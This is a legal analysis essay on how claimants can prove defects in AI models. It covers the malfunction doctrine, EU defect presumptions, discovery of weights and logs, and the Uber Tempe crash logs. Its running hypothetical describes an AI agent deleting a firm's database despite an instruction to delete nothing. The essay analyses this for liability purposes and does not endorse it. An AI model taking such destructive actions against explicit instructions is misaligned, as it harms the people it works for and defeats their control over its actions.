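Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can use the malfunction doctrine when the product is available for inspection. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the Virgin Islands in 2016 when, by her account, the airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The airbag control module should have recorded the deployment and the crash but recorded neither. It contained old fault codes that her expert found suspicious but could not interpret. He recommended taking the module apart, but nobody did.

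In August 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Coates, holding that the doctrine exists for plaintiffs who, through no fault of their own, cannot examine the product. Coates still had the car. She argued that the missing data amounted to the destruction of the product, but the judges answered that she could have examined the module and the rest of the airbag system. They acknowledged that some courts have applied the doctrine to surviving products, though usually with little analysis.

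The court also found that her evidence would have been too weak even if the doctrine applied. The car was fourteen years old, had covered more than 93,000 miles, and had been through three owners and several accidents and repairs, any of which might have introduced a fault after Ford sold it. By contrast, the opinion cites a case in which a jury could infer a defect in a coffee maker that its owner had used only once.

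This ruling is hard to reconcile with *Jarvis*, where experts for both sides had examined the van. Judge Selna was also more lenient in *St. John*, where the product kept no record of its failures. Texas law is stricter still. In *Ford Motor Company v. Ridgway* (2004), Justice Hecht wrote that section 3 does not accurately restate the state's law, although Texas allows circumstantial proof in some cases.

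An AI model differs from an old car in ways that help a claimant. Weights do not wear out, so unless someone has changed them, a fault that appears today was there on the day of release. The Third Circuit was wary of the malfunction doctrine partly because a car has usually left its maker's control by the time of an accident, so more things could have caused it. That concern is weaker for a model hosted by its developer, who still controls it when the failure occurs. However, the agent software or the customer's instructions could also have caused the failure.

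However, the *Coates* rule on inspection could hurt the firm in the deletion case. If the developer has kept the version involved and the firm's experts can test it, a court might insist on a specific defect. If the developer has deleted that version, the firm has a much better argument for an inference. A third possibility is that the firm might be able to send the model text but not see its weights. Experts could then measure a tendency but not look for a mechanism, which is much more limited than being able to inspect a car. Coates lost partly because she did not carry out her own expert's recommendations, so the firm should still ask for fuller access and keep a record of any refusal.

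### A product that sometimes fails anyway

The malfunction doctrine works best for products that almost never fail unless they are defective. Language models make mistakes even when they are as good as current methods allow, so a single mistake may not indicate a defect.

The difference a background failure rate makes is easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten models has a defective design, so the odds of a defect before any incident are 1 to 9. A deletion multiplies those odds by the ratio

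*r* = P(deletion given a defective design) / P(deletion given a sound design).

If defective models wrongly delete a database once in 1,000 jobs and sound models do so once in 10 million, *r* is 10,000, and one deletion raises the probability of a defect from 10 percent to about 99.9 percent. If sound models do it once in 2,000 jobs, *r* is only 2, and the probability rises to only about 18 percent. The failure is equally shocking in both cases, but its weight as evidence depends on how often a reasonably designed model would have done the same thing. Measuring that rate takes many repeated runs.

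The closest case on this problem is the Idaho Supreme Court's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc.* (2021). Linda Black suffered second-degree burns during a treatment that passes electric current through pads on the skin. Her therapist said that in nearly 300,000 treatments he had seen burns only with pads from one production lot, on Black and three other patients. His staff had thrown her pads away, so she relied on the malfunction doctrine. But the machine's manual mentioned reports of burns beneath the pads, and the court held that a jury cannot infer a defect from an injury that is a known result of the treatment.

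This seems too strict. If the therapist's account was accurate, the burns appeared with a single lot after years without any, as would be expected from a defect even in a treatment with a known risk. But the court noted problems with the foundation of his affidavit, so the evidence may have been weaker than it sounds.

Developers commonly warn that their models make mistakes, and a court that followed *Black* might treat the deletion as a known risk. The firm could answer that the manual in *Black* named the injury, whereas "may make mistakes" covers almost any failure. A warning that agents sometimes delete data against instructions would be closer to the one in *Black*. It would also be evidence that the developer foresaw the harm, which would help the firm argue for a safer alternative design.

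The doctrine also requires a plaintiff to rule out abnormal use and other reasonable causes, which is difficult when people and software act together. In *A Broken Theory*, Beglinger argues that surgical robots need a new doctrine for this kind of claim.

### Counting failures in vehicle-safety law

U.S. car safety regulators can establish a defect by counting failures. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects, and it defines "defect" to include a defect "in performance".

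The first appeals court decision on these provisions, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), concerned wheels that General Motors had fitted to about 200,000 pickup trucks. The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 wheel failures. General Motors said the owners had overloaded their trucks.

The D.C. Circuit held that a component is defective if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes overloading and poor maintenance that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary age and wear do not count. The court rejected both the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures is a defect whatever the cause and General Motors' position that only failures within its stated weight limits should count. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government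 can make its initial case with the number of failures alone, without identifying an engineering cause.

The manufacturer may respond by proving that gross, unforeseeable abuse caused the failures. In their statements, some owners described trucks loaded far beyond their limits, so the appeal court ruled that General Motors was entitled to contest the issue at trial.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that a "significant" number of failures means more than a trivial number, and not necessarily a substantial percentage of the vehicles. The failures must also be clear. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit distinguished broken wheels, which plainly show a defect, from a case built on circumstantial evidence that cars had performed badly.

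Driving software fits this approach well. A regulator could define a defect as a car's failure to stop at red lights and count the failures, without identifying which part of the software was responsible. For an AI agent, a logged deletion that contradicts a logged instruction is similar to a broken wheel, while complaints that an agent behaved strangely are more like the evidence about the X-cars.

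The firm in the deletion case could not rely on the Act directly, because the Act does not govern software agents and its purpose is to get dangerous vehicles repaired, not to compensate anyone. The wheels decision is still a useful model for dealing with customers' mistakes. A lawyer for General Motors had conceded that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and the court expected the company to allow for that. Developers similarly know that some customers give agents more access than a job requires. Under the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a pattern of deletions by blaming permissions it should have expected customers to grant.

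### Europe's presumptions of defect

European law instead moves part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Claimants will sue under their own country's law implementing the directive. With limited exceptions, that law can be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive.

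The directive expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble adds that the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside any commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

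The firm in the invented deletion case could not use any of this, because only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had instead erased one person's private photographs, that person could claim for the destruction of the data, and the developer could not exclude its liability by contract.

The photographs' owner would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with trade secrets protected. It could also require the developer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which matters for AI because most claimants could not interpret a file containing billions of weights. The developer can also ask for evidence, such as the owner's instructions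 to the agent.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court presumes some of this in the following situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
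| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

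The last presumption is the most important for AI and the least certain. The directive's definitions do not explain "excessive difficulties" or "likely", so national courts will have to interpret them. A claimant could fairly argue that finding a mechanism inside a large model is excessively difficult. The developer might answer that rerunning the model costs little and that the claimant should at least have tried.

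A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The developer might use logs to show that the agent software dropped the instruction to delete nothing, or repeated runs to show that the model almost never deletes anything in those circumstances. Separately, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect comes from software or updates still within its control. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. That defence will become harder to use as methods for examining models improve.

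If the model was a component of another company's product, its developer can try to show that that company's design or instructions caused the defect. But when both companies are liable, the injured person can hold them jointly liable without having to work out how much each contributed.

Two earlier European rulings anticipated the new rules, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's highest court held that pacemakers could be defective because their product group failed significantly more often than normal, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), it allowed national courts to infer defect and causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling suits AI models particularly well because every copy of a model has the same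 weights. A claimant would still need to show what failure rate is normal.

### Design choices a jury can see

Claimants can also avoid having to prove what happened inside the model by challenging company decisions that ordinary people understand. They might blame a missing safeguard and use the company's documents to show that it knew about the danger. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, since settled, was a claim about design.

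Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine how such a trial might go. A company makes an app with filters, usage limits and prompts that pass worrying conversations to someone who can help. It turns these off by default because visible guardrails reduce engagement, and a vulnerable user then suffers serious harm. At trial, the plaintiffs produce internal emails and the results of A/B tests, which compared versions of the app on users. They compare the released product with the one the company could have released, and tell the jury that the company didn't have to design it this way.

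The trial is hypothetical and was written by lawyers who advise companies on their risks, so it provides little evidence of how often plaintiffs will win. It does show that this approach is attractive because the documents can prove both that a safer design was feasible and that the company knew of the risk. In the deletion case, the firm might find that the developer had built a confirmation step for destructive commands and switched it off to make the agent faster, which a jury could understand without any explanation of the model's weights.

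The firm would still have to prove causation. Its own employee might have approved the deletion without reading the warning, or the supplier of the agent software, not the developer, might have decided to omit the confirmation step.

Published safety standards are unlikely to settle such arguments. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive and that violating one rarely establishes liability by itself. They expect courts to be especially cautious with AI standards, which are appearing before engineers have much experience with accidents. A standard could still help an expert show that a safeguard was feasible.

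### Proposals for stricter liability

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose replacing inquiries into causation with strict liability or no-fault schemes when human and machine contributions to a harm cannot be separated. They argue that this happens because modern agents behave randomly, adapt to their circumstances and change course as they interact with users. The schemes would be designed for particular industries or would place responsibility on the enterprise.

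*Acting with AI* (2026) describes a related problem with foreseeability. Neither a developer nor a user can predict the exact steps an agent will take, which makes it hard to say that either should have foreseen the harm. One answer it discusses is to ask whether this type of failure was foreseeable, since the type can be foreseen even if the particular failure cannot. The paper warns that without a way to divide responsibility, either victims will go uncompensated or developers will face unpredictable liability that discourages innovation.

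The argument that contributions cannot be separated is strongest when a person and an agent have developed a plan together over many exchanges. It is less convincing in the deletion case, where a good log would distinguish the firm's instruction, the message the agent software passed on and the model's command. Better records would solve part of the problem without a new liability scheme.

Even under strict liability, the Restatements require the claimant to prove a defect. Only a true no-fault scheme would remove that requirement.

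Lawmakers have started with whether AI is a product. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that Assembly Bill A5607 would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims and set content and privacy requirements for their providers. The bill's supporters say it follows a model bill that EPIC, a privacy organisation, developed with two other advocacy groups. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and two weeks later a committee approved it and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Such a law would remove one obstacle for chatbot plaintiffs, but they would still need a way to prove a defect.

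US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most new legislation of this type. He argues that general rules on harm, fraud and contract can already deal with AI, as they dealt with earlier technologies. He also argues that legislators cannot predict how a fast-changing technology will develop, and that early laws may protect large companies from competitors because those companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

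This is a good reason to be wary of detailed rules about how developers must build their models. It is a weaker objection to Europe's presumption against defendants that withhold evidence, which applies to every kind of product and requires no forecast about technology. *Coates* also shows that the general law can be uncertain about what happens when the product exists but does not show why it failed, which is the question an AI claimant needs settled.

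### When a specific defect is still worth finding

Inference is least useful when the parties explain the same incident differently. In the deletion case, the model's developer and the agent software's supplier will probably blame each other's products. A jury could accept that something malfunctioned without being able to say which product did. Evidence of a particular fault in one of them might be the only way to decide.

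Punitive damages also require more than proof of a malfunction. The *Bookout* jury made them possible by finding that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, and a plaintiff who seeks them against an AI developer will need similar evidence about what the company knew. Emails showing that the developer saw the model delete protected data and released the model anyway would be damaging, even if the developer didn't understand the mechanism. Proof that its engineers had identified the fault and knew how to correct it would be more damaging.

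Developers have their own reasons to look for a specific cause. A developer that traces the deletion to a bug in the agent software has a strong defence, and under the European directive such evidence could rebut a presumption. But the search may instead uncover the model defect that the claimant could not find.

Finally, a product can sometimes be fixed without knowing exactly why it failed. General Motors could replace a broken wheel without knowing why it broke, and a developer can block destructive commands or require a person to confirm them, which may be the quickest way to prevent another deletion. It is harder to tell whether retraining the model has worked. If the new version passes every test, the fault may be gone, or it may remain in situations that nobody tested. More tests would reveal it only if they happened to include one of those situations, so a developer that wants to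 know whether retraining removed the fault has to understand what produced it.

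## Getting and preserving the model, its logs and its training records

An investigator studying why a model failed needs the version that failed, and developers replace their models often. In the hypothetical deletion case, the firm might take weeks to decide whether to sue. By then the developer may have released a new version, and its servers may have erased the log of the agent's session. The firm's first job is to get everyone who holds evidence to stop deleting it.

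### What can disappear

The weights are only part of what the firm needs, because the same weights behave differently under different settings and instructions.

| Record | What it is for | How it can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Running the model that issued the command | The developer retires the version, or changes it and keeps the name |
| Serving software | Checking for bugs in the code around the model | Engineers update it continually |
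| System prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's | Seeing what else the model was told | Its author edits it and keeps only the current text |
| Sampling settings, which control the random choice of text | Repeating the run under the same conditions | Defaults change, and many logs omit them |
| Tool outputs, such as replies from the database | Seeing what the model knew when it acted | The connected systems change or, as here, no longer exist |
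| Inference logs | Proving the act and counting similar ones | Servers delete them on a timetable, or users delete their chats |
| Training checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training | Finding when the behaviour appeared | They are large, and developers clear them to free storage |
| Data manifests, lists of the training files and their sources | Tracing the behaviour to data | Staff leave, and catalogues change |
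| Internal test results | Showing what the developer knew | Teams scatter them, and lawyers may claim privilege |

Courts have already dealt with several of these losses. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. In one, Canada's immigration department had been deleting its officers' visa-processing spreadsheets every day, so an applicant who challenged a refusal could not get them. The judge remarked that this might not be best practice but ordered no change. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about software that screens job applicants, Workday said it no longer had access to the data its lawyers had used for an internal audit.

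Other records survive but are hard to find. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's models. Meta's witness testified that the company had been unable to find evidence of what it had downloaded. Meta later produced a former employee's download logs. The authors learned of two internal data catalogues that nobody had searched only because a document Meta had produced linked to them. The court allowed further discovery in November 2025, five months after it ruled for Meta on the main copyright question.

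A request should also describe records by what they contain, so that the opposing party cannot defeat it by arguing over terminology. When the *Mobley* plaintiffs asked for tests of bias, Workday answered that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no evaluation data existed, although its own fact sheet mentioned statistical testing for bias, and the court accepted the answer.

### The duty to keep evidence

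In American courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic records. It applies when a party did not take reasonable steps to keep information it should have kept, and that information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order what is needed to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The harshest penalties are telling jurors to presume that the missing records were unfavourable and deciding the case against the party that lost them. Both require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

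Intent to destroy evidence is hard to prove when a server deletes logs on a schedule. A developer that lost the log before it had any reason to expect a claim would probably face no penalty. If the claimant promptly sends a letter identifying the session, the developer will find it much harder to call a later deletion innocent.

Courts are also reluctant to punish a party severely without proof that evidence was actually lost. eDiscovery Law's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Mktg. Sales Practices* summarises a 2012 ruling about a car whose data recorder Toyota had inspected without giving the plaintiffs a chance to attend. The plaintiffs could not show that Toyota had altered or deleted anything, so the court declined to end the case in their favour and ordered a cautionary jury instruction instead. Model files are easier to protect than a car, because the developer can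 make an exact copy before anyone runs a test.

In the deletion case, the supplier of the agent software holds much of the evidence, but this evidence is harder to get because the firm has not sued the supplier. Cen and colleagues note that outsiders to a lawsuit have stronger protection against demands for access. Two companies can also each deny responsibility for the same records. In *Mobley*, Workday said that data about applicants belonged to its customers, and the customers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers held the data.

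### The DNA-software cases

A party that has preserved evidence may not have to hand it over. In federal civil cases, each side can obtain information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. A developer may object that the firm requesting access to the model's internals has not shown why it needs them, and the firm may be unable to show this without seeing them. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22. They use "privatization of proof" to describe a private party controlling the evidence, being able to demand a justification for access, and being able to withhold what the other side needs to justify it.

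Criminal courts have repeatedly faced the problem with TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples containing material from several people. It produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if they had not. Defendants have asked for its source code to check how it calculates this ratio.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused a defence request for TrueAllele's source code. A declaration supporting the request had shown a good understanding of TrueAllele's method, and the court thought that this, along with public patents and articles, undercut the need for the code. On this reasoning, a defence weakens its request by understanding the method better. The reasoning also overlooks that programmers can implement the same method in many ways, some of them faulty.

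For example, in 2016 a federal court ordered the release of the code for FST, another program that used the same general method as TrueAllele. An audit found that FST left out genetic locations that carried little information, and that its documentation did not disclose this. Later work showed that leaving out these locations could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

FST helped the defendant in *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which a New Jersey appeals court allowed an independent expert to examine TrueAllele's code before the hearing on admissibility. The Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief supporting access, welcomed the decision in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The court noticed that TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof that it worked. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts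 New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes the judge, who wrote that independent code review is "critical when determining reliability" in appropriate cases, especially where civil liberties are at stake.

The prosecution asked the court to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics, the company that sells TrueAllele, the prosecution argued that testing, not code review, had exposed the problems in FST and in a third program, STRmix. The two accounts may be compatible, because testing can show that results are wrong and reading the code can show why. The prosecution's argument is stronger for language models, because experts learn about them mainly by running them.

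*Pickett* is an exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings with disputes over access to source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The test for admissibility made little difference. Under *Frye*, which depends on general acceptance, state courts refused 12 times and granted access once. Under *Daubert*, which includes testability among its factors, state courts refused all three requests, while one federal court granted access. The three successful requests were among the more recent, and in each the defendant pointed to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

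A civil claimant starts from a somewhat better position because the developer is a party to the lawsuit and owes discovery directly. But these defendants usually lost even though they faced prison. The firm should look for its own equivalent of FST, such as a published investigation tracing another agent's deletions to a training choice its developer had not disclosed. An unexplained incident like the one at PocketOS would help less.

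### A test for access to AI evidence

Cen and colleagues count seven kinds of access that a developer has and a claimant usually lacks:

- the model itself;
- its data;
- documentation of how the developer designed it;
- logs and other records of its use;
- expertise;
- compute, meaning processing power;
- infrastructure, the tools that make experiments practical.

Lawyers tend to argue about the first four, but a copy of the weights is of little use to a firm without the machines and expertise to run them.

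One kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who cannot get the weights might learn as much about a model's tendencies from good documentation, unlimited queries and enough compute to run thousands of trials. But to support a claim about a mechanism, the claimant needs more than queries, perhaps experiments that the expert designs and the developer's staff run under supervision.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges that builds on this and draws on existing rules about relevance, necessity and proportionality.

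The judge first compares the evidence each side has. The test ends if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with all the developer's evidence.

Next, the judge compares the request with a baseline, the minimum access the claimant would need to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

*B*(request) / *R*(request) ≥ *B*(baseline) / *R*(baseline),

where *B* is the benefit to the claimant, measured by what equivalent access would cost to create independently, and *R* is the risk to the developer, which takes in both the size of a possible loss and its likelihood.

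Finally, the developer may offer a substitute, such as a secure inspection room or a neutral expert. It must be equally useful for what the claimant wants to prove and must not lower the ratio. A developer determined to protect a secret could instead let the jury draw an unfavourable inference.

Suppose the baseline in the deletion case is the ability to query the model version involved. Using invented figures throughout, this has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $20,000, a ratio of 10. Logs of similar deletions, with a benefit of $600,000 and a risk of $40,000, have a ratio of 15, so that request passes. A copy of the weights might have a benefit of $100 million, the cost of recreating them. But if handing it over carries a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, the risk is $20 million, and the request fails because its ratio of 5 is below the baseline.

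The arithmetic shows that the test relies on a poor measure of something's value as evidence, which is the cost of recreating it. Cen and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can know in advance whether access will prove the claim. The test's first step may cause more trouble for AI claimants. A developer could say that its own researchers cannot explain the deletion, so the claimant firm couldn't either, and the test would end there. The firm could avoid this by asking for access to measure the model's tendency to make such deletions, which anyone able to run the model can do.

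### The fight over OpenAI's data and logs

*New York Times v. Microsoft* shows how long such disputes can take. The Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other newspapers joined. They wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI left it to the newspapers' experts to search the training data, and gave them two virtual machines (simulated computers on its own systems) for the purpose.

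In November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results disappeared from one machine. The newspapers say OpenAI's engineers erased them, and that the recovered files had lost the folder structure and names that made them usable. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change to the machine, and that the change wiped a temporary drive where the Times had wrongly stored its searches. OpenAI also says that no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again. Whoever was at fault, experts who work on an opponent's computers should agree on a backup before they start.

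The newspapers then demanded that OpenAI admit or deny using particular works, which OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million separate requests. The two sides eventually agreed on a search for six-word sequences from the articles and for the newspapers' web addresses. Cen and colleagues point out that this can miss paraphrases, short quotations and copies on other sites. In the deletion case, exact matching would work well for finding deletion commands in the training data, since commands have a fixed form, but badly for finding examples that taught the model to disregard a prohibition, which could take any wording.

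Chat logs caused a longer dispute. The newspapers wanted the logs so they could find out how often ChatGPT reproduced articles for its users. In November 2024, almost a year after the Times sued, they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving output logs, despite a letter asking it to. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The parties later agreed to end the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept what it had already saved and continued to preserve logs connected with the newspapers' websites.

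The Times first asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce an anonymised sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not explained how this endangered users' privacy, given the protective order already in force. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and produce only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the rejection of that proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says it has complied.

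In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she put off deciding whether to penalise OpenAI. The older logs are useful because tests of the current product cannot show how it behaved without the filter. If the developer in the deletion case adds a block on destructive commands after the incident, the firm will need logs from before the change for the same reason.

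The unfiltered sample also matters for measuring a failure rate. A set containing only failures leaves out the total number of cases needed to calculate the rate, and whoever designs the search decides what counts as a failure.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal law shows the risk of assuming that a computer was right when the party relying on it holds the records of its errors. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly before a court could admit its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, which the Post Office had wanted, according to Law Gazette. Criminal courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that civil courts never had an equivalent presumption.

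Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. They could in principle rebut the legal presumption that the computer was working correctly, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Fujitsu, which built Horizon, kept a log of known errors, and in a later civil case the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs had caused false discrepancies in branch accounts. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, citing the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

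Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing it and letting courts admit challenged computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after the minister chose to seek changes to court rules instead. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked in the same debate how anyone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that made it.

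On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which is responsible for those rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. That worry is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now uses computer records. However, the draft was about compliance with existing conditions on hearsay and would leave the presumption in place. The committee's June amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the part of the rules on hearsay, where the new provisions would go.

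In the deletion case, the developer might produce a log to prove that the model never received the instruction to delete nothing. The firm should then ask for the logging system's error records, because without them it would have little basis for disputing the log.

### What the developer can fairly protect

Developers have good reasons to resist some requests. Competitors could exploit disclosed training methods and data mixes, and logs contain other people's private conversations. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and no court could get the weights back. Searching very large data sets is also expensive.

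Few of these objections apply to preservation. Keeping a copy of the weights takes storage space but reveals nothing. Checkpoints take more space, so a developer could reasonably offer to keep only some from the stages of training that matter. Preserving other customers' logs does affect their privacy, and a narrow order like the one that replaced OpenAI's general duty is easier to defend than an indefinite one.

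Courts can usually limit the risks of production without refusing access. A protective order can restrict trade secrets to named experts. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let those experts run them there, as long as it does not read their work. For logs, it can remove identifying details and control copying, as OpenAI says it did. OpenAI's sample also left out business customers and those who connect to its models through their own software, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A firm that uses an agent would probably be in one of those groups. It can consent to disclosure of its own session, but would find it harder to argue for disclosure of other companies' records.

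Judges can limit costs by ordering a sample first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, the court had a sample of emails restored from backup tapes before deciding on the rest, then made the employee who wanted them pay part of the bill. But judges should be careful about accepting a developer's description of the burden. In *Kadrey*, the court refused access to some raw training data because a Meta paper had called it "massive" compared with the data Meta used. Meta had written that passage to explain why it preferred a smaller, better set of examples, and the passage did not address the cost of producing the rest.

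### A preservation request for the deletion case

The firm should write to the developer and the agent software's supplier within days of the incident. Its request, adapted for each company, could read:

1. Suspend automatic deletion for our account. Keep the full record of the session, including every message, tool output, command, error and time.
2. Keep an exact copy of the weights that served the session, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any alteration. Keep the serving software and its configuration, and a record of the type of chip it ran on.
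3. Keep the system prompt, sampling settings, tool permissions and confirmation rules in force at the time, and a history of later changes.
4. Keep logs of other sessions in which this version issued destructive commands, and a random sample of all its sessions involving databases.
5. Keep the training checkpoints, data manifests and grading instructions that relate to tool use or obeying prohibitions. Include catalogues, dashboards and former employees' files, whatever your staff call them.
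6. Keep test results, incident reports and lists of known errors for the model, the serving software and the logging system.
7. Do not run tests on the only copy of anything, and give us notice before you inspect evidence that you cannot copy.
8. Tell us within seven days what you have already deleted, when, and who else may hold a copy.

The firm must also preserve its own evidence, including the instruction it gave the agent, the permissions it granted, database backups and employees' messages about the incident. OpenAI has accused the Times of deleting records of its own use of OpenAI's models, and the developer would look for similar deletions by the firm. If either company refuses to confirm that it has suspended deletion, the firm should ask a court for a preservation order immediately and argue later about who may see the records.

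## Reconstructing the incident from logs

Once the companies in the deletion case have preserved their records, the firm's experts can work out what happened and in what order. Logs are the best evidence for this because the system wrote them at the time, before anyone was arguing about blame. They are much weaker evidence of why the system acted that way. Investigators of two car crashes had unusually detailed logs, but in both cases they needed other evidence to establish a defect.

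### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. In their 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to list how the software had classified Herzberg at each moment and where it expected her to go.

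| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
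| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the car took no emergency action for the next second. A warning sounded at 0.2 seconds, as the car began to slow. The operator took the wheel almost at the moment of impact and braked only afterwards.

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was doing about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 360 feet away, several times the distance it needed to stop. The NTSB traced the failure to identifiable design choices. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had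 deliberately added the one-second pause to stop the car braking for false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision once the second was up, the car would only warn the operator and slow down gradually.

Nobody could have learned these rules from the log alone. It shows that the prediction reset after changes in classification, but investigators needed Uber's explanation of the software to know that the changes caused the resets, and whether a pause was programmed or due to a slow computer. Uber cooperated with the investigation, but a claimant would have to get the same explanation through discovery.

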